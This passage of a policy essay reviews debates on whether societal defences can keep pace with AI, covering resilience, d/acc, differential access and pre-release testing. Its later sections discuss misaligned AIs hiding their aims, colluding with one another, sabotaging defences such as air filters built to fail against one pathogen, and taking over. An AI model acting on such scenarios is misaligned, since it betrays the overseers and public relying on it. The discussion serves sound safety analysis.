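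One answer is that fuzzers gave little help to people without skills. A fuzzer reports a crash, and somebody who understands the program has to work out whether the crash is dangerous and how to exploit it. The hacker in Addis Ababa gave his models vague instructions, and they found the flaws, wrote the code and collected the data for him. The history of fuzzers shows that powerful tools can favour defenders when both sides need expertise to use them, but it is much weaker evidence about tools that supply the expertise.

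Kapoor and Narayanan write that during the earlier transition, worms for a time completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and fifteen-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think government action to improve security could plausibly have reduced the harm. The companies and their customers recovered, but the example is a limited guide to pandemics, because deaths can't be reversed the way a website can be restored from a backup.

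Proponents of this view expect trouble this time too, and name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks is more pessimistic about power and water systems. Their operators often take years to install security patches, and he thinks this is very hard to change. Small businesses are exposed as well. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that at least one in five cyber incidents in the previous year targeted a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and that in about a quarter of those the attacker exploited a system flaw. As the headline suggests, such companies could do a lot with cheaper AI, but many don't have the staff or the money to use it.

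Kapoor and Narayanan propose paying for the defence of these organisations. They want hospitals and schools, as well as technology companies, to have AI-assisted "red-teaming", in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also want bug bounties to cover more than technology companies' products. They say Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and other companies use a powerful model to secure critical software, is important but insufficient. "Ordinary institutions are enough" is therefore a slightly misleading name for their view, which depends on somebody funding and organising those institutions properly.

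### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect and not harm that has already occurred.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A ban on releasing a model, for example, falls on the developer and its honest customers, not on the criminals who might misuse it.
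- It bypasses the normal process of government, typically through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention can have one mark or all three, and the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out precaution, but they want governments to consider less restrictive alternatives first. They put voluntary testing before release low on the scale and consider export controls on chips a modest step. Licences for developers and restrictions on open-weight models would rank much higher on it.

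People who hold this view expect limits on access to AI to become more intrusive over time. As models become cheaper to train, more people will be able to build dangerous ones, so a government that is serious about limiting access will have to control more of what companies and researchers do. It might start with licences for a few large companies and end up deciding what research people may publish. AI also won't be the last technology that people can use for both good and harm, and each new one could lead the government to extend its powers further. If the limits fail anyway, perhaps because of a single breakthrough in training, a society that relied on them will have few other defences.

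The history of encryption offers some support for this. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the government had succeeded, it would have weakened one of the best defences that ordinary people have against hackers. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention that the public accepted expanded FBI surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite.

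The COVID-19 response was not entirely ordinary by these standards. Before vaccines were available, many governments used emergency powers to close schools and businesses, which restricted millions of people who had infected nobody. The virus was already causing harm, so these measures were less precautionary than a ban on an untried AI model would be. But an argument that the pandemic proves normal government is enough has to account for the year before most people could get a vaccine.

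Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of intervention to say where they would stop, for example whether they would ban open-weight models or prevent researchers from moving between countries. That is a fair question, but it is also fair to ask Kapoor and Narayanan how much harm would persuade them that resilience was failing and that stronger limits were justified. They do not specify this in their essay.

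### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a January 2024 interview with TIME that companies should publish their models as widely as possible, so that progress would be fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". He said harmful AIs would then face "smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as criminals face the police. The interviewer objected that the police have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have if models were open. LeCun replied that many Americans can get very powerful weapons. When the interviewer asked how well that was going, LeCun said guns were a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI.

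A more basic problem with LeCun's argument is that it depends on defenders having better AI, but if developers publish their best models, attackers get them the same day. Defenders would need other advantages. Aspen Digital suggests several, including greater computing power, many more people and legitimate access to their own systems, but warns that none of these automatically becomes a defence. LeCun still held his view in 2026, when he told a United Nations meeting that the security dangers were "very widely overstated" and compared limits on AI to limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century (transcript in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). The comparison is a good reminder of the harm restrictions can do, but it doesn't explain how a hospital would defend itself.

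### Dangers that nobody predicted

Thompson accepts much of the case that AI is a normal technology. In May 2026 he noted that American unemployment was still below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable. He is more worried about security. As Kapoor and Narayanan report his argument, AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it can develop dangerous abilities that its developers didn't expect. For instance, a company might train a model to write better software and find that it has also become good at breaking into other people's systems. That makes past technologies a poor guide, and Thompson thinks the government needs the power to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

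Kapoor and Narayanan answer that resilience does not depend on predicting where a danger will come from. This is true of many defences, such as offline backups, which can let a hospital recover from a kind of attack nobody had imagined. It is less true of defences that look for something specific, such as a DNA-screening program that compares orders with a list of known dangers, or the PCR tests that cannot find a previously unknown virus.

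But surprise is a problem for Thompson's approach too. A government can't ban a model for an ability nobody knows it has, so it first has to test the model, preferably before release. In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary scheme under which companies can give the government up to 30 days to examine a powerful model before they release it. Kapoor and Narayanan had already described a proposal of this kind as relatively mild. If surprise is the main worry, the two sides may be closer than they sound in their essays.

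### Progress too fast for institutions

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disagrees more deeply with Kapoor and Narayanan. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), it predicted that within two to ten years AI would start to improve itself in a loop, with each generation helping to build a better one. If so, institutions that take decades to adapt would be much too slow.

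Kapoor and Narayanan argued that AI spreads slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples was a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They also cited a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replied that Kapoor and Narayanan were looking at the most cautious users. In another study, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for a hospital committee to approve it. The adopters who matter most in the group's scenario are the AI companies, which have every reason to use their latest models immediately.

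This argument weakens the economic half of the normal-technology view more than the security half. Kapoor and Narayanan say that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works, so they never claimed that slow adoption would protect anyone from misuse. For defence, slow adoption is a disadvantage. A hospital that takes five years to start using a new tool avoids the tool's mistakes during that time, but it also goes without the tool's protection. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that institutions are slow to adopt AI, those institutions will need more help.

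The AI Futures Project also doubts that ordinary defences would work against a superintelligent AI. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will protect you from everyone except the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, which nothing will stop. Spy agencies, which do face such enemies, worry less about passwords than about whether their staff are loyal. The equivalent for AI is making sure that the systems share our aims. The group argues that there is no defence if both the attackers' and the defenders' AIs are misaligned.

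In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero and that more research could settle the question. They expected companies to notice bad behaviour long before giving a system real power. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner asked for them as fast as possible would not be given a more important job. If an AI learned to hide its aims, they thought better detection methods and the same downstream defences would help.

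The AI Futures Project argues against this reasoning using COVID-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers," who saw the rising number of cases and expected a disaster, from "base-raters," who pointed out that the world usually doesn't change very quickly. The growthers were right, and the AI Futures Project thinks that treating a risk as speculative repeats the base-raters' mistake, because people who are very uncertain end up behaving as if they were safe. One pandemic can't show that growthers are usually right, and the group also mentions the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. But COVID-19 shows that governments that wait for certainty may lose the weeks when acting is easiest.

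In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which clarifies much of the dispute. They agreed that AI will remain a fairly normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt this will happen, because they think such systems would have to learn from long experience in the real world. The three contributors from the AI Futures Project gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. In a footnote, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

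In the statement, both camps forecast that even in early 2029 AI would not be able to discover new science independently. That already looks wrong, because by 2026 AI systems were proving new mathematical results, including one that disproved a central conjecture in geometry. Mathematics is unusually easy for AI, since a computer can check a proof without running an experiment. These results therefore don't refute Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about the real world, but they do suggest treating the more cautious forecasts with some suspicion.

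For now, the two camps want many of the same policies, including independent audits and whistleblower protection. They also agree that nobody should rely on alignment as the last line of defence, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project went further and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), partly by slowing research and partly by making AI companies more transparent. Kapoor and Narayanan already support more transparency, but by their standards slowing research would need a very strong justification, because it would be precautionary and would restrict people who have harmed nobody.

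## The view that defences must be built ahead of the threat

Vitalik Buterin shares Kapoor and Narayanan's dislike of plans that put a small group in charge of powerful AI, but he doesn't expect good defences to appear by themselves, because companies build what is profitable and protection often isn't. In November 2023 he proposed d/acc. The "d" stands for several things, including "defensive", "decentralised" and "differential", which means developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones.

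His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), covers four kinds of defence. Physical defence includes solar panels and batteries that keep a home running when the grid fails. Biological defence includes air filters, quick tests and wastewater monitoring for new viruses. Cyber defence makes computers harder to break into. Information defence helps people recognise false claims. For example, Community Notes lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts.

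Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 to show how these defences might work together. A day after scientists sequence a new virus, people's pocket air testers can detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine will take weeks, but most people are in no hurry because their buildings already filter the air. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and two months later the outbreak is over. The most important countermeasure in 2020 took 335 days to arrive, whereas most of the protection in Buterin's story is in place before anyone knows what the virus is, so nobody has to design, test or deliver it during the emergency. But fitting out the world's buildings would take years, so the work would have to start long before the outbreak.

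Buterin sums up his preference as "armor the sheep" over "hunt down all the wolves". A government would have to watch everyone to catch every attacker in advance, and a hostile AI might take over the surveillance and use it against the public. A good air filter works even when nobody knows who the attacker is, and even when the authorities are wrong. Buterin complains that the WHO took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 was airborne, and that vaccine mandates caused a lasting political backlash.

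### A stronger AI without an easy win

Vitalik Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* applies the same thinking to misaligned AI, which in the scenario's worse ending attacks people with engineered pathogens in 2030. Buterin objects that medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, yet people's defences have hardly improved. He thinks clean air, early detection and stronger immunity could cut the spread of an airborne disease ten- to twentyfold, and he expects them to make such an attack likely to fail at least in part. The attack could still be terrible, but an AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose, so a high chance of partial failure might deter it from trying.

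This depends on three conditions that Buterin sets out. The hostile AI must not already control the security forces everywhere, be able to hack every country's defences at once, or have persuaded people that defending themselves is pointless. He admits he is more optimistic than most experts about defending against hacking. An AI that finds software flaws is dangerous if only attackers have it, but if developers have one too, they can remove the flaws before releasing a program. He suggests that people guard against manipulation by using a personal AI that runs on their own device and acts in their interests. At first it might be enough for politicians, officials and programmers to have one.

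The first condition looks the weakest. Buterin himself worries that governments will get lazy and all rely on one supplier for their security systems. If they do, Abram Demski's objection that the best AIs might all be on the same side becomes very hard to answer.

Buterin still wants AI companies to be more transparent and superintelligence to come later. But he thinks it is dangerous for any company or country, even a well-meaning one, to get far ahead, because defence only works if others nearly keep up. This makes him more sympathetic to open models than many people who worry about AI are.

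The criticism of d/acc that Buterin found most compelling was that filters and secure software would be fine if the world had fifty years, but some people expect superintelligence in about six. His first answer is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, giving them a strong reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week. Kapoor and Narayanan would surely call that an extraordinary intervention, and it is a striking proposal from someone who distrusts central control. It suggests that Buterin doesn't think defensive technology would be ready in time if AI advanced that quickly.

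### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a more systematic way to decide which defences to build. They trace a harm through five stages: somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation starts at the third stage. People can make the dangerous use harder or less attractive (avoid), keep it from causing harm (defend), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy).

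Suppose terrorists plan to use AI to attack a city's electricity supply. To avoid the attack, governments can agree to track down and prosecute such groups across borders, and get better at spotting intruders in the grid's networks. To defend against it, the grid's operator can use AI to find and patch flaws, and share warnings with other operators. To remedy the harm, hospitals can keep backup generators and engineers can rehearse restarting the grid. The generators would be just as useful after a storm, so they are worth buying even if there is never an attack.

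Bernardi and colleagues also describe a cycle that a society must keep repeating, in which it identifies a risk, works out possible responses, puts the best ones into practice and measures whether they work. They define resilience as the capacity to do this. Putting responses into practice is often slow because it needs public understanding, capable institutions and sometimes agreement between countries. For example, societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known.

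*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter account by Bernardi, uses cars as a more encouraging example. Road deaths rose with the number of cars until around 1970, then fell even as the number of cars kept growing. Manufacturers added seat belts, airbags and crumple zones, and governments enforced speed limits. Someone who trusts ordinary institutions can fairly count this as a success, but it came after decades of deaths. A society that adapted to engineered pathogens at the same pace might not get another chance to adapt.

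Resilience can also affect which AI models are safe to release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the same model as acceptable in one society and too dangerous in another, depending on how much harm each can absorb. A country where every DNA supplier screens its orders could therefore tolerate a more capable biology model. But it is hard to know how resilient a country is before something goes wrong because, as Bengio and colleagues note, most efforts to build resilience to AI are largely untested.

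### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former board member of OpenAI, calls the time available for this work the "adaptation buffer". She uses it in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a reply to *Superintelligence Strategy*. The term appears to be hers, and *Helen Toner*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, credits her with the concept.

Toner notes that the world's best model costs more and more to train, while the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls quickly. A good gaming computer can often do a task that needed a world-class computing centre a couple of years earlier. A government can therefore track the best models by watching a few huge data centres, but to keep a specific ability away from terrorists it needs the ever more intrusive controls that Kapoor and Narayanan warn about. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear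 bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to investigate anyone with a large enough plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner concludes that governments should prepare defences before a dangerous AI ability spreads beyond the few companies that first have it. During that delay, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They might train the staff of power and water companies, stockpile protective equipment, or develop antivirals that work against many viruses. Many of these measures don't need AI. Toner presents them as illustrations and says she isn't an expert in either field.

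Defenders can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of an ability or by forecasting it earlier. Suppose an ability appears in a leading model in January and in an open-weight model eight months later, in September, a lag that Ee and Kraprayoon base on past trends. If tests the previous July had shown that the ability was coming, defenders would have fourteen months to prepare instead of eight. Moderna needed less than fourteen months for its original vaccine, but the redesigned Omicron boosters took more than eight months to be authorised.

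Even so, the threat will keep growing while defenders prepare. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. At that rate, they would quadruple during an eight-month buffer. Defenders who were ready in September for January's model would already be behind the best models.

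Toner accepts that her strategy could fail. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She is also less hopeful about using buffers against AI takeover, because people have long dealt with criminals who have new tools but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

### Giving defenders a head start

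A developer with a dangerous model can use the buffer to give defenders access first. Ee and Kraprayoon helped coin the term "differential access" for this approach in a May 2025 report. In its mildest form, a developer offers a low-risk security tool to everyone and helps hospitals adopt it. For a riskier model, the developer might give verified security researchers a version with fewer restrictions. It would share the most dangerous models with only a handful of organisations.

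Anthropic's Project Glasswing is close to the strict end in limiting access. In April 2026 it gave the company's Mythos model to a small group of organisations. The 2025 report had proposed a very similar coalition. It named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as possible members, and all three joined Glasswing. OpenAI gives more defenders access to its models, at levels that vary by user.

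Any such scheme leaves people out. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) points out that the British AI Security Institute could test Mythos and the EU had been offered access, but most governments had nothing comparable. According to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so a hospital that is invited to use it might not be able to afford it. Each organisation with access is also another place from which a spy or criminal could steal it.

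Differential access is also partly at odds with d/acc. Ee and Kraprayoon want the largest possible gap between defenders and attackers, while Buterin fears large gaps because he doesn't trust whoever is ahead. They could probably agree on a delay of a few months, since that would leave nobody permanently in charge, but they would disagree about a delay of several years.

### An Operation Warp Speed for cyber defence

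In June 2026 Ee and Kraprayoon argued that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a plan for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. Their cyber version of Operation Warp Speed would use government money and coordination to decide whom to help first, turn AI models into usable tools, and get them to defenders.

Ee and Kraprayoon call the first task triage. One approach is to start with companies that protect many others, since a better tool at a large cloud provider helps thousands of its customers. Another is to start with sectors where an attack would do the most harm, such as energy, water, transport and communications. They would also consider how long repairs take. A power grid with good fail-safes may recover in hours, while a damaged water plant could take days. Shared software matters too. Attackers recently inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a component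 of many AI agent systems, to steal login details from anyone who installed it.

The second task is translation, which means turning what a model can do into tools that defenders can use. A model that is excellent at finding flaws may still be useless to a water company that can't risk interrupting its pumps. Ee and Kraprayoon want national laboratories to supply "digital twins", detailed simulations of real control systems, so that engineers can test defensive tools without putting the water supply at risk. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems. Governments could also promise to buy any tool that meets a set standard, much as they ordered vaccine doses before the trials had finished.

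The last task is to distribute the defences. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work inside hospitals, ports and utilities, perhaps recruited through a national service programme like AmeriCorps. Many of these organisations have got by with weak security because there were too few skilled human attackers to target them all. Cheap AI attackers could quickly end that shortage.

Six days before the proposal appeared, President Trump had taken a step in this direction by ordering the creation of a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse began work in July as the Gold Eagle initiative. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes its aims as using AI to find flaws faster, avoiding duplicate scans by federal agencies, and sending out fixes in order of priority. The announcement didn't explain which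 infrastructure operators would take part, whether they would have to install the fixes, or how the programme would deal with operators short of money and staff. The initiative therefore covers much of the triage but little of the other two tasks.

### How far the COVID-19 comparison goes

Ee and Kraprayoon compare restrictions on a dangerous model to a lockdown. COVID-19 overwhelmed hospitals because patients arrived faster than staff could treat them, and AI may now find software flaws faster than programmers can fix them. Lockdowns slow the spread of infection and restrictions slow the discovery of flaws, which gives people time to respond. They compare AI tools for patching flaws and sorting them by urgency to the vaccine, and essential services with weak defences to the vulnerable people who should get it first.

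They use China as an example of a country that bought time and didn't use it well. A harsh first lockdown eliminated the virus within China's borders, and for the next two years people could travel freely inside the country. But its vaccines were weaker than the mRNA vaccines, and many elderly people didn't take them. When the government ended its "zero-COVID" policy, the virus killed huge numbers of people. China had had far longer than eight months to prepare, and it knew exactly which threat was coming and who was most at risk.

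The warning is good, though a little unfair to China's lockdowns. Most people in China had received some vaccine by the time the virus reached them, while people in New York in March 2020 had none. The delay saved lives, though fewer than it could have. China could also choose when to end its policy, whereas defenders against AI threats can't choose when their buffer ends, because it ends when somebody else releases or steals a comparable model.

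The comparison is weakest once a countermeasure exists. An attacker can compare a software patch with the old version of the program and learn what the flaw was, whereas a virus can evolve to escape immunity, as Omicron did, only through random mutations that happen to spread well. A slow rollout is therefore worse for software than for vaccines. Vaccinating half a town usually makes the other half a little safer, because the virus has fewer people to spread through, but if only half of a company's customers install a published patch, the rest may be in more danger than before. Vendors can reduce the danger by alerting critical operators privately before publishing, but the more operators they tell, the harder it is to keep the secret.

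Operation Warp Speed also had a single, well-defined target. A cyber version would have to keep working as each new AI model found flaws that the last one had missed. The flu vaccine might be a better comparison, because health services have to update and deliver it again every winter.

### Tools that help both sides

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, objects that it is surprisingly hard to decide which technologies are defensive. Many countries call their nuclear weapons defensive, and programs that find software flaws are also hard to classify. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that AI security tools may introduce new flaws and that attackers may exploit automated decisions. For example, an attacker might trick a tool that disconnects infected computers into disconnecting healthy ones.

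One reply is to choose the tools more carefully. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange argues that protein-design AI helps people who make medicines and people who want to cause disease about equally. He doesn't consider that good enough, because he thinks biology already favours attackers. He prefers tools that can trace a pathogen to the laboratory it came from, which could deter attackers but would be of little use to them. He also borrows a test from Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who asks how long a rival state or terrorist group would need to turn a new technology into a weapon.

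Air filters pass this test easily. The test is less helpful for software, where defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and attackers can use the same tools to find it. Defenders can't avoid these dual-use tools, so they have to get them before attackers do and fix flaws quickly.

### Who would do the work

Moulange's main complaint is that people announce defensive tools and then don't get them to defenders. Researchers write that a new AI tool will speed up vaccine development, but don't ask vaccine developers whether they need it or whether it beats what they already use. Even a useful tool may take a month to get working because its instructions are bad. Many of his colleagues in pandemic preparedness had received no special access from any major AI company. He wants randomised trials that measure whether a tool makes defenders faster, like the trials that measure whether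 AI helps novices with laboratory work.

Cyber defence is short of people as well. Timothy Haugh, a former director of the US National Security Agency, wondered in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* whether the government's cyber offices, including "what is left at CISA", the federal cybersecurity agency, could seize the moment. Ee and Kraprayoon admit that training skilled staff could take years even if hospitals and utilities offered higher pay. A buffer of eight months is too short for that, so a programme launched in that time would mostly have to take engineers from other work. Improving the tools of companies that already protect thousands of customers seems more realistic, though it doesn't help a small water company that isn't a customer.

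Defences are also hard to fund, because safety benefits many people who don't pay for it. Nielsen points out that the makers of the COVID-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He faults d/acc for not explaining how to make safety profitable. Purchase guarantees and Buterin's liability rules are partial answers. Another is the defensive acceleration programme run by the start-up investor Entrepreneur First. According to 80,000 Hours, it covers founders' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000. The programme may produce some good companies, but it is tiny next to the nearly $1 billion the US government committed to developing Moderna's vaccine.

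Nielsen worries most about what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivially easy to make once somebody knew how. He doesn't claim that any exist. If none do, he considers d/acc very sensible. If some do, he thinks the only sensible protection is not to discover them, and faster work on defence can't ensure that. Of Buterin's proposals, only the emergency cut in computing power might delay an AI's discovery of such a recipe, and that cut would last a year or two.

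## The view that defences will fall behind

A buffer of several months helps only if defenders can do enough in that time. People who expect defences to fall behind think defenders can't, for two reasons. The first is that AI may improve faster than laws, agencies and supply chains can respond, giving criminals and terrorists new abilities before anyone is ready for them. The second is that AI may be misaligned, in which case the systems best able to design defences would also be the ones threatening people. Money and quicker government would help a great deal with misuse but might do nothing about misaligned AI, and could make matters worse if the money paid for defences that a hostile AI had designed.

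### AI progress and the pace of government

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act. He writes that AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code in 2022, but by 2026 were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. If progress continues for another year or two, he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

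The trend in hacking is at least as steep. *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of findings from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. If the length doubles every four months and a law takes three years to go from first draft to enforcement, it would double nine times in those three years, and models would be completing tasks about 500 times as long as those they could complete when drafting began.

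Slow institutions can cope with a fast technology if they work on several problems at once. Suppose a government needs 18 months to respond to each new threat, and one appears every six months. If it can work on all of them in parallel, the number of open threats will stay at about three. If it has the staff for only one at a time, it will have dealt with two threats out of six after three years, and the backlog will keep growing. The FDA reviewed the COVID-19 vaccines in about three weeks, but that was a single emergency with the whole agency's attention.

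Governments can't easily solve this by legislating earlier. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He has seen this with Anthropic's own voluntary safety rules. A fixed list of requirements can direct 95% of the company's compliance effort to things that matter very little, while leaving out some of the biggest risks. Laws are much harder to rewrite than a company's own rules.

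For this reason, Anthropic spent 2025 supporting laws that only required AI companies to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. Amodei decided that binding rules were needed after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He thinks such rules would have been hard to design in 2024, and he worries that the first government actions of 2026 are at least a year late. That would put the right time for binding rules around 2025, when Anthropic was asking only for transparency. If a company that builds the models could act too late, a legislature probably will too.

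### Testing models before release

Amodei wants governments to treat the most powerful AI models roughly as they treat aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to pass outside tests, run by either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

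This proposal is not adaptation in Bernardi and colleagues' sense, because it changes which AI systems people can get. It has two of Kapoor and Narayanan's three marks of an extraordinary intervention, since it is precautionary and restricts developers and their honest customers. It lacks the third, because Congress would pass it in the normal way and Amodei wants protection against politicians using the power to reward friends or punish enemies. His company, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in the details because a large developer can afford compliance more easily than a small one, although the rules would bind Anthropic's releases first.

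A bigger difficulty is that an American law wouldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing an open-weight model. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the most advanced models at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A government that blocked a dangerous model might therefore gain only half a year. Amodei proposes an alliance of democracies that would coordinate their rules and keep advanced chips from rivals. That could lengthen the delay, but defenders would still have to use the time to improve their defences.

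Amodei expects that, if governments act quickly, AI will give people better protection from threats than they have ever had. He wants the alliance to build AI cyber-defences together, and thinks faster approval of medicines could help with biodefence, although he believes attackers have a strong advantage in biology. He is also encouraged that politicians have become unusually willing to act. He warns, however, that the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, in which case he would consider harsher rules. He is best read as saying that defences will fall behind if governments allow every model to be released as soon as it is finished.

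### Whether a friendly rival would exist

The argument about misaligned AI would hold even if Congress acted immediately. In July 2025 Kokotajlo reposted Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong with his own comments. He agreed with Buterin that a real attack would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, that slower AI progress would leave more room for defence, and that betting everything on building one dominant AI is dangerous. He also accepted that careful preparation could stop any particular attack, provided a friendly AI of similar strength did the preparing.

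Buterin's reply relies on the world's second-strongest AI to fit buildings with sensors and filters. Kokotajlo doubted that an AI would be available to do this, because in his version the second-strongest AI is on the same side as the strongest. He imagines that in 2028 the scenario's two leading companies, the fictional American firm OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, buy up, join with or crush their competitors. Wonderful technologies follow, but nearly all come from these two companies' AIs, which are working together towards aims that nobody intended.

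Kokotajlo thinks AI would be improving so fast by then that a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose. The stronger system might find an attack that the weaker one had missed, or a way to sabotage its countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead. But at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy, known as the "alignment tax", to delay a company by more than three months. If both estimates are right, a company that did this work would fall too far behind for its AI to help.

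Davidson thought a six-month lag would be fine, because deploying physical infrastructure takes years, and so would an AI takeover. But the faster each side can build, the more a lag matters. If both sides double their stock of robots every six months, a defender who starts six months late has half as many as the leader, which might be enough to deter an attack. If stocks double every month, the same defender has one sixty-fourth as many.

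Davidson's reply holds if just one AI is trustworthy, as long as its owner is independent of the leader and not hopelessly behind. He concluded that the world would be much safer than Kokotajlo thinks if just one laboratory solved alignment, and that this was a reason not to merge all the AI projects into one. This seems right but incomplete, because slow construction hinders defenders more than it hinders a biological attacker. Fitting filters in every building takes years, while a pathogen needs no factories to spread. Davidson's argument is therefore stronger against an AI that needs an army than against the biological attack in the scenario, where it is weakest unless people have already installed the filters.

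Even a country that survived the first attack might not be safe. Kokotajlo pointed out that France could keep its power grid running through a cyberattack and still face a huge force of robots and drones built by the American and Chinese economies. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought a government might buy military AI from several companies so that no single system controlled all its forces. He didn't find this very reassuring, because the systems might all be misaligned and cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they won.

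### Whether AIs would side with one another

Davidson asked why misaligned AIs would cooperate with one another rather than with people. If several of them were plotting, one could expose the rest in return for a reward. He thought people would have an advantage in offering such deals because they have courts and contracts that they intend to keep using, while an AI planning to break the law and seize power would find it harder to make believable promises. He compared the plotters to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another once they have destroyed the rule of law.

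Thane Ruthenis replied that humans could neither check nor enforce an agreement with a superintelligence, and that it would betray them once they were no longer useful to it. If they asked it for tools to verify its promises, he argued, it would find a way to make the tools useless. Finnveden favoured offering deals, but thought it less than 50% likely that people would offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if that would prevent a takeover. He also thought that beyond some level of AI ability, people could no longer judge which AI was telling the truth about the others.

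Davidson's proposal requires several AIs with conflicting interests, at least one of which gains more from honesty than from joining the plot. Unlike the argument about a friendly rival, it doesn't require any of them to be trustworthy. Demski's objection that companies train their systems with similar methods and data is a problem here too, because ten companies might produce ten AIs with similar goals, leaving a negotiator few conflicts of interest to use.

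### Defences withheld or built badly

Demski argued that misaligned AIs would sabotage people's defences. He also thought that a superintelligence would choose a better method of attack than any people could list, and that Buterin's case against a biological attack therefore proves little. This second argument is hard to assess because it would count equally against any defence anyone could describe. The sabotage argument is more useful because people can look for sabotage. Another commenter under Kokotajlo's post gave a concrete example of sabotage, in which the AI supplies air filters that work against every virus except the one it plans to use.

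Davidson thought his check against experts' lists would make it risky for the AI to withhold ideas, because people who caught it could retrain it and perhaps remove the misalignment. Kokotajlo answered with an analogy to OpenAI. If its leaders cared a lot about preventing a concentration of power, he wrote, they would be designing better ways to govern the company and lobbying to make them compulsory for everyone. They aren't doing this, but nobody treats that as proof of bad intent, because people disagree about whether they should. An AI could likewise fund many impressive defensive projects and leave out the few that would stop it.

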